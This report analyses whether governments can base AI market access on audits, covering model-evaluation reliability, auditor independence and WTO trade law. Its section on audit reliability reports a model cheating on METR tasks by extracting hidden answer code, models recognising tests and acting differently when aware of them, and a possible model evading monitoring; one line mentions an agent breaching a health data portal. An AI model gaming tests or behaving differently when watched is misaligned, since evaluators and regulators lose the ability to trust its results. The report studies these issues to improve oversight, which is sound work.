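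A club's influence would depend on the size of its market. Suppose a country's developers earn €50 million a year in club countries, and meeting the club's standard would cost them €80 million. Their government has little reason to join. If new members raise those earnings to €100 million, joining becomes worthwhile, and the club's market grows again. Early members bear the cost of refusing imports while the club is too small to change anyone's behaviour, so they probably need to include at least one large economy.

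### Could existing scores decide who passes?

The World Internet Conference scorecard is the obvious candidate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Trager's co-authors, co-led the programme that produced it. Researchers used laws, official announcements and other public material up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and rated each country on each indicator from Tier S (highest) to Tier D. They treated Tiers S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements".

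The countries did best on institutions, where 51% of the assessments reached the top two tiers, and worst on accountability, where 27% did. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents.

One indicator covers mutual recognition and cross-border enforcement. It asks about six things:

1. The country's accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement.
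2. The country has an agreement with another on regulating AI.
3. People can bring cross-border complaints about AI.
4. Since 2024, officials have worked with another country on an AI investigation or enforcement.
5. Since 2024, a court or authority has issued a decision about a foreign AI provider.
6. Foreign AI services must go through a compliance review or market-access procedure.

| Tier | What a country needs |
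|---|---|
| S | All six |
| A | Items 4 and 5, plus item 3 or 6 |
| B | Item 4 or 5 |
| C | Item 3 or 6 |
| D | None of items 3 to 6 |

Fewer than 30% of the countries reached Tier S or A, and the study's totals imply that the number was seven. But the tiers are a poor measure of recognition, because a country that had only signed agreements of both kinds would be in Tier D, while one that recognised no foreign certificates could reach Tier A. Even item 1 concerns accreditation in general, not AI.

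No government should attach legal consequences to these scores. The World Internet Conference itself warns readers not to treat them as a judgment or a ranking. A "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they had chosen, so a government that publishes little can look worse than it is. A country can also look better than it is, because rules in a single state or province can count. The researchers verified their evidence, but their method did not include visits or a formal hearing for governments, whereas FATF gives a country months to dispute a draft.

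A government with a bad score would also ask who wrote the study. Its writers came from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference, and its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but Beijing would hardly accept a trade ban based on a study by American universities with help from OpenAI.

An audit body could still use the scores to choose which countries to visit first, and many of the 130 questions would be worth asking during those visits. It would need to add more countries to the 24, though, such as Malaysia, where American and local officials have been trying to trace AI chips.

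## Are AI audits reliable enough to decide access?

AI audits are good enough to justify a short delay while someone examines a model more closely, but few could justify shutting a developer out of a market for years. Before a government bases access on an audit, it needs to know that the auditor measured the danger the government cares about and that a second auditor would get much the same result. The auditor also has to be free to report bad news, and the finding has to stay true after the developer updates the model. Auditors had trouble with each of these requirements in 2025 and 2026, especially when testing models.

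### One model, several scores

In June 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

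| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; the tasks can't measure this range reliably |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Its usual method makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. But breaking into a test environment takes skill, so a government worried about hacking might learn more by counting the cheating as a success. If that government admitted only models below a certain ability level, METR's usual method would make it easier for a cheating model to get in.

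METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI. This judgment seems reasonable, but a foreign regulator could not check it by rerunning METR's tests.

Regulators could make developers bear this uncertainty. In the single-author preprint *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes that in safety-critical uses, the worse end of the confidence interval must also meet the standard. Suppose a government refused models with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would pass on METR's usual estimate of 11.3 hours but fail under Saparning's rule, because the interval extends to 40 hours. This caution would also keep out harmless models that are hard to measure.

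A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents a task to the model and carries information from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on these games with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for the model. The standard harness kept only the notes Astra chose to write. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations.

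Those two results came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when reasoning effort was set to "none".

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to see what a model can do with its maker's help. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities should usually care more about the second, because a criminal would pick whichever set-up worked best. But officials might mix up the two, as news reports have. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness.

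### Models that recognise a test

A test is also a poor guide if the model behaves differently outside it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 12 models could tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 746 transcripts, 413 of which came from tests.

Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. If that continues, tests will become less trustworthy for the newest models, which are the ones governments most want to test.

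However, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The measurement was also flawed because the judges' answers depended partly on which model had written the transcript. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

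There is better evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, in which researchers altered a model's reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed thoughts about being tested, and fewer when they added such thoughts. A good audit result can therefore be due partly to the model's awareness of the test.

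Regulators faced this problem with Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to read records of what a model does for real users, but usually only the developer has those records.

### Would another auditor get the same result?

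Government AI institutes have tested the same models to check how reliable their results are. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore first got a score of 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the US 96.4%. After comparing code and logs, the institutes found that they had extracted the model's answers in different ways and allowed it different amounts of text. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

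On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3% in Britain to 82.7% in the US. Debugging could not resolve this difference, because the US testers had deliberately spent more time on their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step. An access rule would have to specify how hard auditors must try to get the model's best performance, or a developer could look for an auditor who wouldn't try very hard.

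In the network's third joint exercise, which tested agents, members used AI models to grade the agents' behaviour and people to check the grades. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI graders disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. In the hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the institutes may have underestimated what the agents could do.

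Scores also depended on chance. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one model solved 45 of 79 hacking tasks on some attempts but not on others, so an auditor who tried each task once could have got a quite different score the next day. The write-ups of the exercise also conflict, since Seah and colleagues found that more randomness in the output hurt the performance of the model they call E, while UK AISI reports in its summary that this happened to model F.

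The most useful comparison so far is probably a June 2026 study by two institutes, one Singaporean and one Korean. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models leaked confidential information while doing ordinary office jobs, such as preparing files for new employees. The two institutes shared the scenarios, the marking criteria and the AI grader, but each built its own testing software. The table gives the results for the six scenarios that Singapore designed, with 60 runs per model at each institute.

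| Model | Correct and safe, Singapore's software | Correct and safe, Korea's software | Safe, Singapore's software | Safe, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

If the pass mark for "correct and safe" were 50%, model B would be legal in Singapore and banned in Korea. Baek and colleagues think such gaps show how hard it is to reproduce results with separately built software.

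But in the table, both institutes ranked the three models in the same order on the combined measure, and they nearly agreed on how often B was safe. Most of the gap in B's scores came from how often it finished the job correctly, which a regulator concerned about leaks could ignore. Governments could therefore recognise each other's results more safely if they asked narrow questions and avoided pass marks close to the scores that models get.

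Narrow questions also help the grader. Baek and colleagues asked whether an agent had disclosed any API keys (passwords for software) in an email, rather than whether it had disclosed anything sensitive. When people checked the AI grader's work, they agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria for the Singaporean scenarios and 95.6% for the Korean ones. The tasks differed from those in the earlier exercise, so better questions may not explain all of the improvement.

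An agent can also score well on safety because it is incompetent. If it never opens the confidential file, it can't leak it. Baek and colleagues excluded criteria that an agent never got far enough to face, and reported how many they excluded. In Korea's runs of its own scenarios, they excluded 19.1% of the safety criteria for model C. A regulator who saw only C's safety score wouldn't know that those criteria had gone untested.

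### What to do after a first failure

Suppose auditors examine 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. The audit catches 80% of the unsafe models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones.

| | Fails the audit | Passes the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe models | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The chance that a failed model is really unsafe is:

8 ÷ (8 + 9) ≈ 47%

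Although the audit classifies 89 of the 100 models correctly, more than half of the models that fail are safe. Safe models are so common that even a small error rate causes many of them to fail. If only one model in 100 were unsafe, the chance that a model that failed was unsafe would fall to about 7%.

A 47% chance of danger is still nearly five times the chance before the audit, so a government shouldn't ignore it. But it doesn't justify a fine, a public blacklisting or a ban of several years. The first penalty should be easy to reverse, such as holding back the new model for a few weeks while a second auditor examines it. Anthropic's Fable was off the market for less than three weeks, which a wrongly accused developer could probably survive, whereas the EU's ban on Kyrgyz airlines lasted 20 years.

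If the second audit has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will fail 6.4 of the eight unsafe models and 0.9 of the nine safe ones, on average. The chance that a model with two failures is unsafe is then:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 0.9) ≈ 88%

That is a much better basis for a long ban, but 1.6 unsafe models pass the second audit and reach the market, in addition to the two that the first audit missed. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, a government could reasonably reject that risk and require a repair before any retest.

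An access rule would also need to limit retests. If an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing each audit, and its developer could order three and keep the best result, it would have about a 49% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8³), assuming the audits' errors were independent. Auditors who use the same test harness tend to make the same mistakes, so failing a second audit would be weaker evidence that a model is unsafe than if their errors were independent. The second auditor should build a separate set-up, as Korea and Singapore did.

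The error rates in this example are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because nobody has a large set of models already known to be safe or unsafe on which to test an audit. Unsafe models may also be the best at recognising tests, in which case 80% is optimistic.

### When the developer changes something

METR has used a sensible shortcut to evaluate updated models. After testing GPT-5, it judged that small improvements on similar models were unlikely to create certain serious risks, including the automation of AI research. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked for important changes in the model's design, training incentives and access to tools, and found none. It also estimated a new time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. This takes much less work than starting again, but it works only if the developer is honest about what has changed.

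A developer can also raise a model's score without retraining it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher once the harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI tested its own product, but ARC Prize later saw Astra make a large gain from similar features. The harness therefore belongs on the list of assumptions that Brundage and colleagues want attached to each finding.

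Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. OpenAI launched Astra about ten weeks after it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, so an annual audit of a single model could be out of date for most of the year. Findings about how the company tests and guards its models would stay current longer.

### Who would do the auditing?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Governments should be equally careful about basing access decisions on such a report.

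The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, promises more outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. National Law Review notes that it sets no qualifications, independence rules or testing methods for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor appointed by the government, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

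If companies pick and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate. Lee and Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, want an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay the auditors. A government agency seems safer, because the companies would presumably control the association.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from a requirement to use accredited auditors, but it is still a good question. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A foreign regulator could use a register to identify an auditor, but registration alone wouldn't show that the auditor was competent.

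The US government may settle some of these questions soon. By early December, the administration's AI task force had set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due around the beginning of February 2027.

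Governments could do more of the auditing themselves, but the US has hardly begun to fund it. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's $15 million would pay for 50 specialists and leave nothing for computing power. The British institute's budget would pay for nearly 300, but Britain can test foreign models only if their developers and governments allow it. Few models are British: Lee and Hedlin cite figures showing that British developers released one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers.

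*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU may need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. The paper, which studied audits in nine industries, recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access, which would ease the shortage of public staff. The paper looked at who does the auditing in each industry, but did not measure whose audits worked best.

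### Could auditing the company be enough?

Given the problems with model tests, a government might prefer to examine only a developer's security and internal controls. The White House Accord mostly takes this approach, and National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

An audit of a developer's security practices can establish who is able to copy a model's weights, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and what happened after the last incident. A second auditor can examine the same records. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can't improve the result, and the finding keeps some value after the next release.

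METR's experience with Sol also supports this. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, and had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. METR says that if a later model appeared to behave better, it might only have learned to evade monitoring. Outsiders couldn't rule that out with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

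But good procedures don't guarantee a safe product. Saparning makes this objection to certificates for management standards, which show that a company followed the right steps but not that a particular system is safe to run. Tessel, the imaginary developer, passed its company audit despite the flaw in its model. An auditor also needs to know what a model can do to judge whether its controls are strong enough, because security that is adequate for a customer-service chatbot would be far too weak for a model that can break into banks.

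An auditor also can't confirm that a control works just by reading about it. Checking a system that is supposed to catch cheating requires making a model cheat and seeing whether the system detects it. That is another model test, with its own errors. Financial auditors make many mistakes even with ordinary records, as the PCAOB's inspections showed, although accountants have had far longer than AI auditors to agree on what a good audit looks like.

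How much a government should rely on a company audit depends on what it is deciding. It could rely mostly on the audit when deciding whether to supply chips or remote computing, because the model doesn't exist yet and the main questions are about security, customers and control. But a company audit isn't enough to decide whether a highly capable model can be sold. A government could require a good company audit before admitting a developer to its market, and use tests of each model to decide whether to hold back its release.

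## Would audit-based restrictions survive a trade dispute?

A ban on AI models that fail a published test would probably survive a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) if developers from every country could take the test and the government applied it fairly. A ban on models from countries that have no AI treaty with the importer would probably fail, unless the importer could show that it acted during an international emergency. But losing the first round may have few consequences, because a government can avoid a binding ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019.

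### Which agreement applies?

The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services, and some treat access conditions more strictly than others.

| Access condition | Agreement | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to export AI chips | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) | Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on exports as well as imports |
| Keeping out an online AI service | General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) | Article II forbids discrimination between countries; other duties depend on what the importer has promised |
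| Testing a car or medical device that contains AI | Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and GATT | The test must not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary |
| Keeping a foreign model out of government offices | GATS | Article XIII exempts most government purchasing |

Governments have never settled whether a downloaded file, such as a model's weights, is a good or a service. Remote computing is also hard to fit under trade rules. GATS protects foreign suppliers, not foreign customers, so a government that forbids its own data centres to serve a foreign developer may not break any of the agreement's main rules.

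Article II of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995) requires a country to treat services from any member no less favourably than "like" services from anywhere else. This most-favoured-nation rule applies to all services, with a few listed exceptions. If a country admits a Japanese chatbot, it can't refuse a "like" chatbot from Brazil. GATT, the WTO's agreement on goods, has a similar rule that also covers exports, so a country that favours the United Arab Emirates over Thailand when exporting chips may have to defend the difference.

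National treatment means treating foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. Market access means, among other things, not limiting the number of suppliers or the quantity they sell. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that in services, both duties apply only in sectors a country has listed in its schedule of commitments.

Most countries wrote their schedules in the 1990s, and none mentions chatbots. But many large economies promised access for data processing and other computer services, and a developer's government would argue that running a model is data processing. The WTO has not ruled on this, but in 2009 its Appellate Body read China's promise on distributing sound recordings to include music sold over the internet, so old wording can cover new technology.

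Article VII of GATS lets a government accept one country's licences or certificates without accepting every other country's. But the government must give other countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar deal, or to show that their own certificates deserve recognition. The article deals with certifying suppliers, so it fits an audit of a developer better than a test of one model.

For goods, Article 6 of the technical barriers agreement goes further by requiring governments to accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. A government could accept Korean tests of AI in medical devices and reject Brazilian ones, but only after examining both.

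### How a country certificate passed at the second attempt

The closest precedent for a country audit is a US import ban meant to protect sea turtles, which drown when shrimp trawlers catch them. In 1987 the US issued rules requiring its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net. Two years later Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, but exempted shrimp from certified countries. To be certified, a country whose trawlers were likely to encounter turtles needed a regulatory programme and a turtle catch rate comparable to those of the US.

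India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained about the US ban. It broke Article XI of GATT, so the US relied on Article XX, which excuses some measures that serve goals such as health or conservation. To use this defence, a government must first show that its measure serves one of the listed goals. It must then show that it doesn't apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries with the same conditions, or that disguises a trade restriction.

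In 1998 the US ban on some shrimp imports passed the first stage of the WTO's legal test. The WTO's Appellate Body found a close and real connection between the ban and the conservation of turtles. The ban exempted farmed shrimp and shrimp from waters without turtles, and American boats had to follow similar rules.

The US failed the second stage because of how officials ran the scheme. In practice, they required every country to adopt essentially the American programme, regardless of local conditions. They turned away shrimp caught with the right device if it came from an uncertified country. They had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the Asian complainants. Applicants also got no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal.

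The US kept the law and rewrote the guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with a different programme if it protected turtles just as well, and uncertified countries could export shrimp caught by boats using the device. Malaysia complained again and lost. The WTO panel found that the ban still broke Article XI but that Article XX now excused it, as long as the US kept making serious, good-faith efforts to reach an international agreement.

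Malaysia argued that the US should have to conclude a treaty before banning imports. Otherwise, it said, any government could offer to negotiate over its own standards and impose them anyway when the talks failed. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2001 because requiring a treaty would have given every country in the negotiations a veto. Malaysia's concern was still reasonable, since a large importer can negotiate in good faith for years while keeping its ban in force.

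This ruling is the best support for Trager and colleagues' view that trade law permits an import ban on AI from uncertified countries. But the revised American scheme admitted a careful boat's catch even if its country was uncertified, and their proposal has no such exception for careful developers. The importing country would be legally safer if it let those developers apply individually.

An AI ban would also face a harder first stage, because a measure to protect human life or public order has to be *necessary*, while a conservation measure only has to relate to its goal. Judges weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it and how much trade it blocks. They also consider whether a milder measure would achieve the same result. An unreliable audit therefore weakens the legal case for a ban. If half the models that fail the audit are safe, the complaining government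 can propose a second audit before any ban as a milder measure.

### A list of countries and a ban on online betting

Argentina placed extra taxes and restrictions on dealings with countries that didn't exchange tax information with it. Carlson (2016), in *Argentina*, counts eight measures, which mostly affected services and their suppliers. Panama complained, and a panel agreed that Argentina had broken the most-favoured-nation rule.

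In 2016 the Appellate Body reversed that finding because the panel had presumed that services from cooperating and non-cooperating countries were "like" without properly establishing that they differed only in origin. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the services were "like", so the law firm White & Case concluded it remained unclear whether a country may take such measures.

*National Tax Regulation, International Standards and the GATS*, a commentary on the case, defends the reversal and points out that services from countries that share tax information may differ from services from countries that don't. A country importing AI could likewise argue that a model whose developer's regulator shares its test records differs from one whose developer's regulator doesn't. The complaining government would reply that customers treat the two models as substitutes, which judges usually take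 as strong evidence that services are alike.

The panel had also found Argentina's system arbitrary because a country could count as cooperative once it had started negotiating an agreement to share information, so Argentina was favouring some countries that still gave it no information. A government would have the same problem if it admitted models from any country that had signed an AI treaty, without checking whether that country complied.

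The betting case, which Antigua and Barbuda brought in 2003, is more relevant to online AI because it concerned a service foreign companies supplied over the internet. The US had promised market access for "other recreational services", and the Appellate Body held in 2005 that this included gambling, although the US said it had never intended that. The US ban on online supply was in effect a quota of zero.

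The US then relied on the GATS exception for public morals and public order. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary, since online betting made fraud, money laundering and gambling by children harder to control. It did not require the US to negotiate with Antigua first. But the US had not shown that it treated domestic and foreign companies equally, because another federal law seemed to let American companies take online bets on horse races.

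A government could use the same exception against a dangerous model. Under GATS, the public order part applies only to a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A model that can shut down hospitals would qualify more easily than one that gives poor tax advice. The government would also have to apply the rule to domestic developers, which could be the harder requirement politically.

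### Who decides what national security requires?

Article XXI of GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or military supplies, or is taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". GATS has a similar exception.

The US says this exception is self-judging, so a panel can't review a government's decision to use it. In one of the steel disputes, the Office of the US Trade Representative argued in its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* that the reference to an emergency describes only when a government acts, which leaves the government to decide for itself what its security requires. This view has some merit, because trade judges don't see secret intelligence and few governments would abandon a defence policy on their orders. But if a government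 only had to cite security, it could escape any trade rule it disliked.

Panels have rejected the American view several times. The first case concerned Russia, which in 2016 made lorries and trains carrying goods from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan go through Belarus, and banned some goods from crossing at all. Ukraine complained. In the WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel divided the decision between itself and the government:

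1. The panel decides whether there was a war or emergency, which could mean armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
2. The panel checks that the government acted during it.
3. The government identifies its essential security interests in good faith. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific it must be.
4. The panel asks whether the measure is at least a plausible way to protect those interests.
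5. If it is, the government alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won, even though it described its interests only vaguely, because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. Saudi Arabia failed the fourth step in 2020. Another panel accepted that it faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no connection between the emergency and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

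The US failed at the first step in the steel disputes. In 2018 it had put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security, and later exempted several countries. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each won a ruling in December 2022. In the report on China's complaint (WTO, 2022), the panel found that the exemptions for Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea broke the most-favoured-nation rule, and that there was no war or emergency to excuse them. 小林's *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置* explains that world overcapacity in steel did not qualify because an emergency had to be at least comparable to war in its gravity.

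USTR (2022) rejected the rulings the same day and said the US had held for more than 70 years that the WTO could not review national security issues. Later that month the US lost another case, over its decision to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. According to metaljunction, the US announced an appeal in that case too.

A government could easily name a security interest in AI. The Russia panel described essential security as including the protection of a state's territory and population from external threats, and an AI system that attacks power stations is clearly such a threat. It would be harder to show an emergency in international relations. An OpenAI agent's breach of a health data portal gave Australia a reason to worry, but Australia and the US remained allies, so a panel following the steel ruling would probably not call the breach such an emergency.

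Chip controls have another defence under Article XXI, whose text is reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025). The second situation it lists includes trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and it requires no emergency. A ban on chips for a Chinese military laboratory fits this fairly well, but a ban covering every company in China would require evidence that ordinary buyers help supply the army. The equivalent clause in GATS covers only services that provision a military establishment, so it would rarely help a government keep out a consumer chatbot.

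### Two bans on the same model

Suppose country A wants to keep out dangerous AI models but has promised market access for the relevant computer services. Tessel, the imaginary developer, is in country B. Under the first version of its restriction, A bans all models from countries that have no AI safety treaty with it, including B. Under the second, A bans any model that fails a published test. Developers from any country, including A, can take the test after six months' notice, and those that fail get written reasons, a retest and an appeal.

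| Rule | Ban based on a treaty | Ban based on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation treatment | Probably fails, since admission depends on where the developer is | Passes, unless the test puts some countries' models at an unfair disadvantage |
| Market access | Probably fails, as a quota of zero for B | Probably passes, as a quality standard |
| National treatment | Fails if A's own models need no equivalent check | Passes, unless the test favours A's developers |
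| Recognition | Fails, unless B can negotiate a treaty or show that its oversight is good enough | Passes if A gives other countries' tests a fair hearing |
| Fair procedure | Weak, since Tessel has nothing of its own to appeal | Passes |
| General exceptions | Probably fails at the second stage | Probably passes if the test is reliable |
| Security exception | Applies only in a few situations, such as an emergency | Has the same limits, but A may not need it |

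A can't justify the treaty ban by calling its AI treaties trade agreements. Article V of GATS lets members of a trade agreement favour one another only if the agreement has "substantial sectoral coverage", and a treaty on AI alone wouldn't have that. The security exception is unlikely to help either, because A could hardly claim an emergency in its relations with every country that hasn't signed. A narrower ban on models from a country it was close to war with would have a much better chance.

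A's best argument is that a treaty gives it information about how foreign developers behave. Argentina made much the same argument about tax. But Tessel protects its model weights well and could prove it, and A would refuse to consider the evidence. To fix the ban, A would need to offer B comparable negotiations and admit developers that pass an individual audit.

The test ban could still discriminate in practice. Suppose 18 of 20 models from A pass, but only 8 of 20 foreign ones do. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, since the foreign models may be more dangerous. But suppose six of the foreign models failed only because they misunderstood questions in A's language. Without those questions, 14 foreign models would have passed, and A would have trouble explaining what the questions had to do with safety. Under GATS, a good regulatory purpose doesn't by itself excuse less favourable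 treatment, so A would have to defend the difference under the general exceptions.

B could also use the betting case to argue that a ban on models that fail A's test is a quota of zero for those models. This argument is weaker than Antigua's, because the US had banned online betting regardless of how honest the company was, while any number of models can pass A's test. If judges accepted B's argument, A could still rely on the exceptions.

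Secrecy could also be a problem, because Article VI of GATS favours licensing criteria that are objective and transparent. A can reasonably keep the test questions secret, since developers would memorise the answers if it published them all, and GATS does not require it to disclose information against its essential security interests. But it should publish what the test measures and the pass mark. A ban based on the classified American measure of hacking ability would be harder to defend, since a foreign developer could not know what it had to achieve.

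Some newer trade agreements also restrict demands for source code, so an audit that requires the code could survive a WTO dispute and still violate another treaty.

### China's complaint about American chip controls

China has already challenged the American chip controls. On 12 December 2022 it requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute (DS615), over the restrictions the US had announced that October. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's claims, which include breaches of the ban on export restrictions, the most-favoured-nation rule, and the duty to publish trade rules and administer them fairly. China also cited the agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

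The export restrictions probably break Article XI unless the security exception covers them, so a panel would spend most of its time on that exception. Taiwan and Russia both asked to join the consultations, with Taiwan citing its 26% share of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. The US answered both requests on 9 February 2023, and in its reply to Taiwan, USTR reserved its position that the WTO can't review national security issues.

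In January 2026 USTR still listed the dispute as pending, with no panel. A complainant can normally ask for a panel 60 days after requesting consultations, so China has apparently chosen not to. It may see little use in a victory that the US would appeal. China also restricts some of its own exports on security grounds and may not want a panel to examine that defence closely.

### What a win is worth without an appeal

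In a normal WTO case, a panel's report becomes binding unless a party appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser then keeps the illegal measure, the winner can ask permission to suspend trade benefits of equivalent value. An appeal stops this process until the Appellate Body decides. That body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. The US has blocked all appointments for years, and by December 2019 only one member was left.

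Many governments that lose a WTO case now appeal to the Appellate Body, which is not functioning. Lester's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* calls this appealing "into the void". The panel's report never becomes binding, and the winner can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate. The US appealed the steel rulings this way, which put the cases on hold indefinitely, according to Mondaq's *United States notifies intent to appeal WTO panel reports on Section 232*. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that the US did so again in February 2026, after China won a case about American tax credits.

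The US block on Appellate Body appointments shows no sign of ending. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the US said that members had not addressed its fundamental concerns about the dispute system. *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 23 June the US blocked a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies, for the 98th time.

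The EU, China and others have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* notes that later members of the agreement include Japan and Peru. The US has not joined, and WTO rules allow this kind of arbitration only when both sides agree.

The value of a legal win therefore depends on the opponent. China could get a binding decision if the EU banned a Chinese model after an unfair test, but if the US did so, China could win before a panel and get nothing further from the WTO. Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the EU to retaliate without the WTO's permission when an opponent appeals a panel ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

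Even a binding win would come late for an AI developer. Ukraine asked for consultations in September 2016, and the panel's report came out in April 2019. China waited more than four and a half years for its steel ruling. A model barred on the first day of such a case would be obsolete by the end, and the WTO does not normally compensate anyone for sales already lost.

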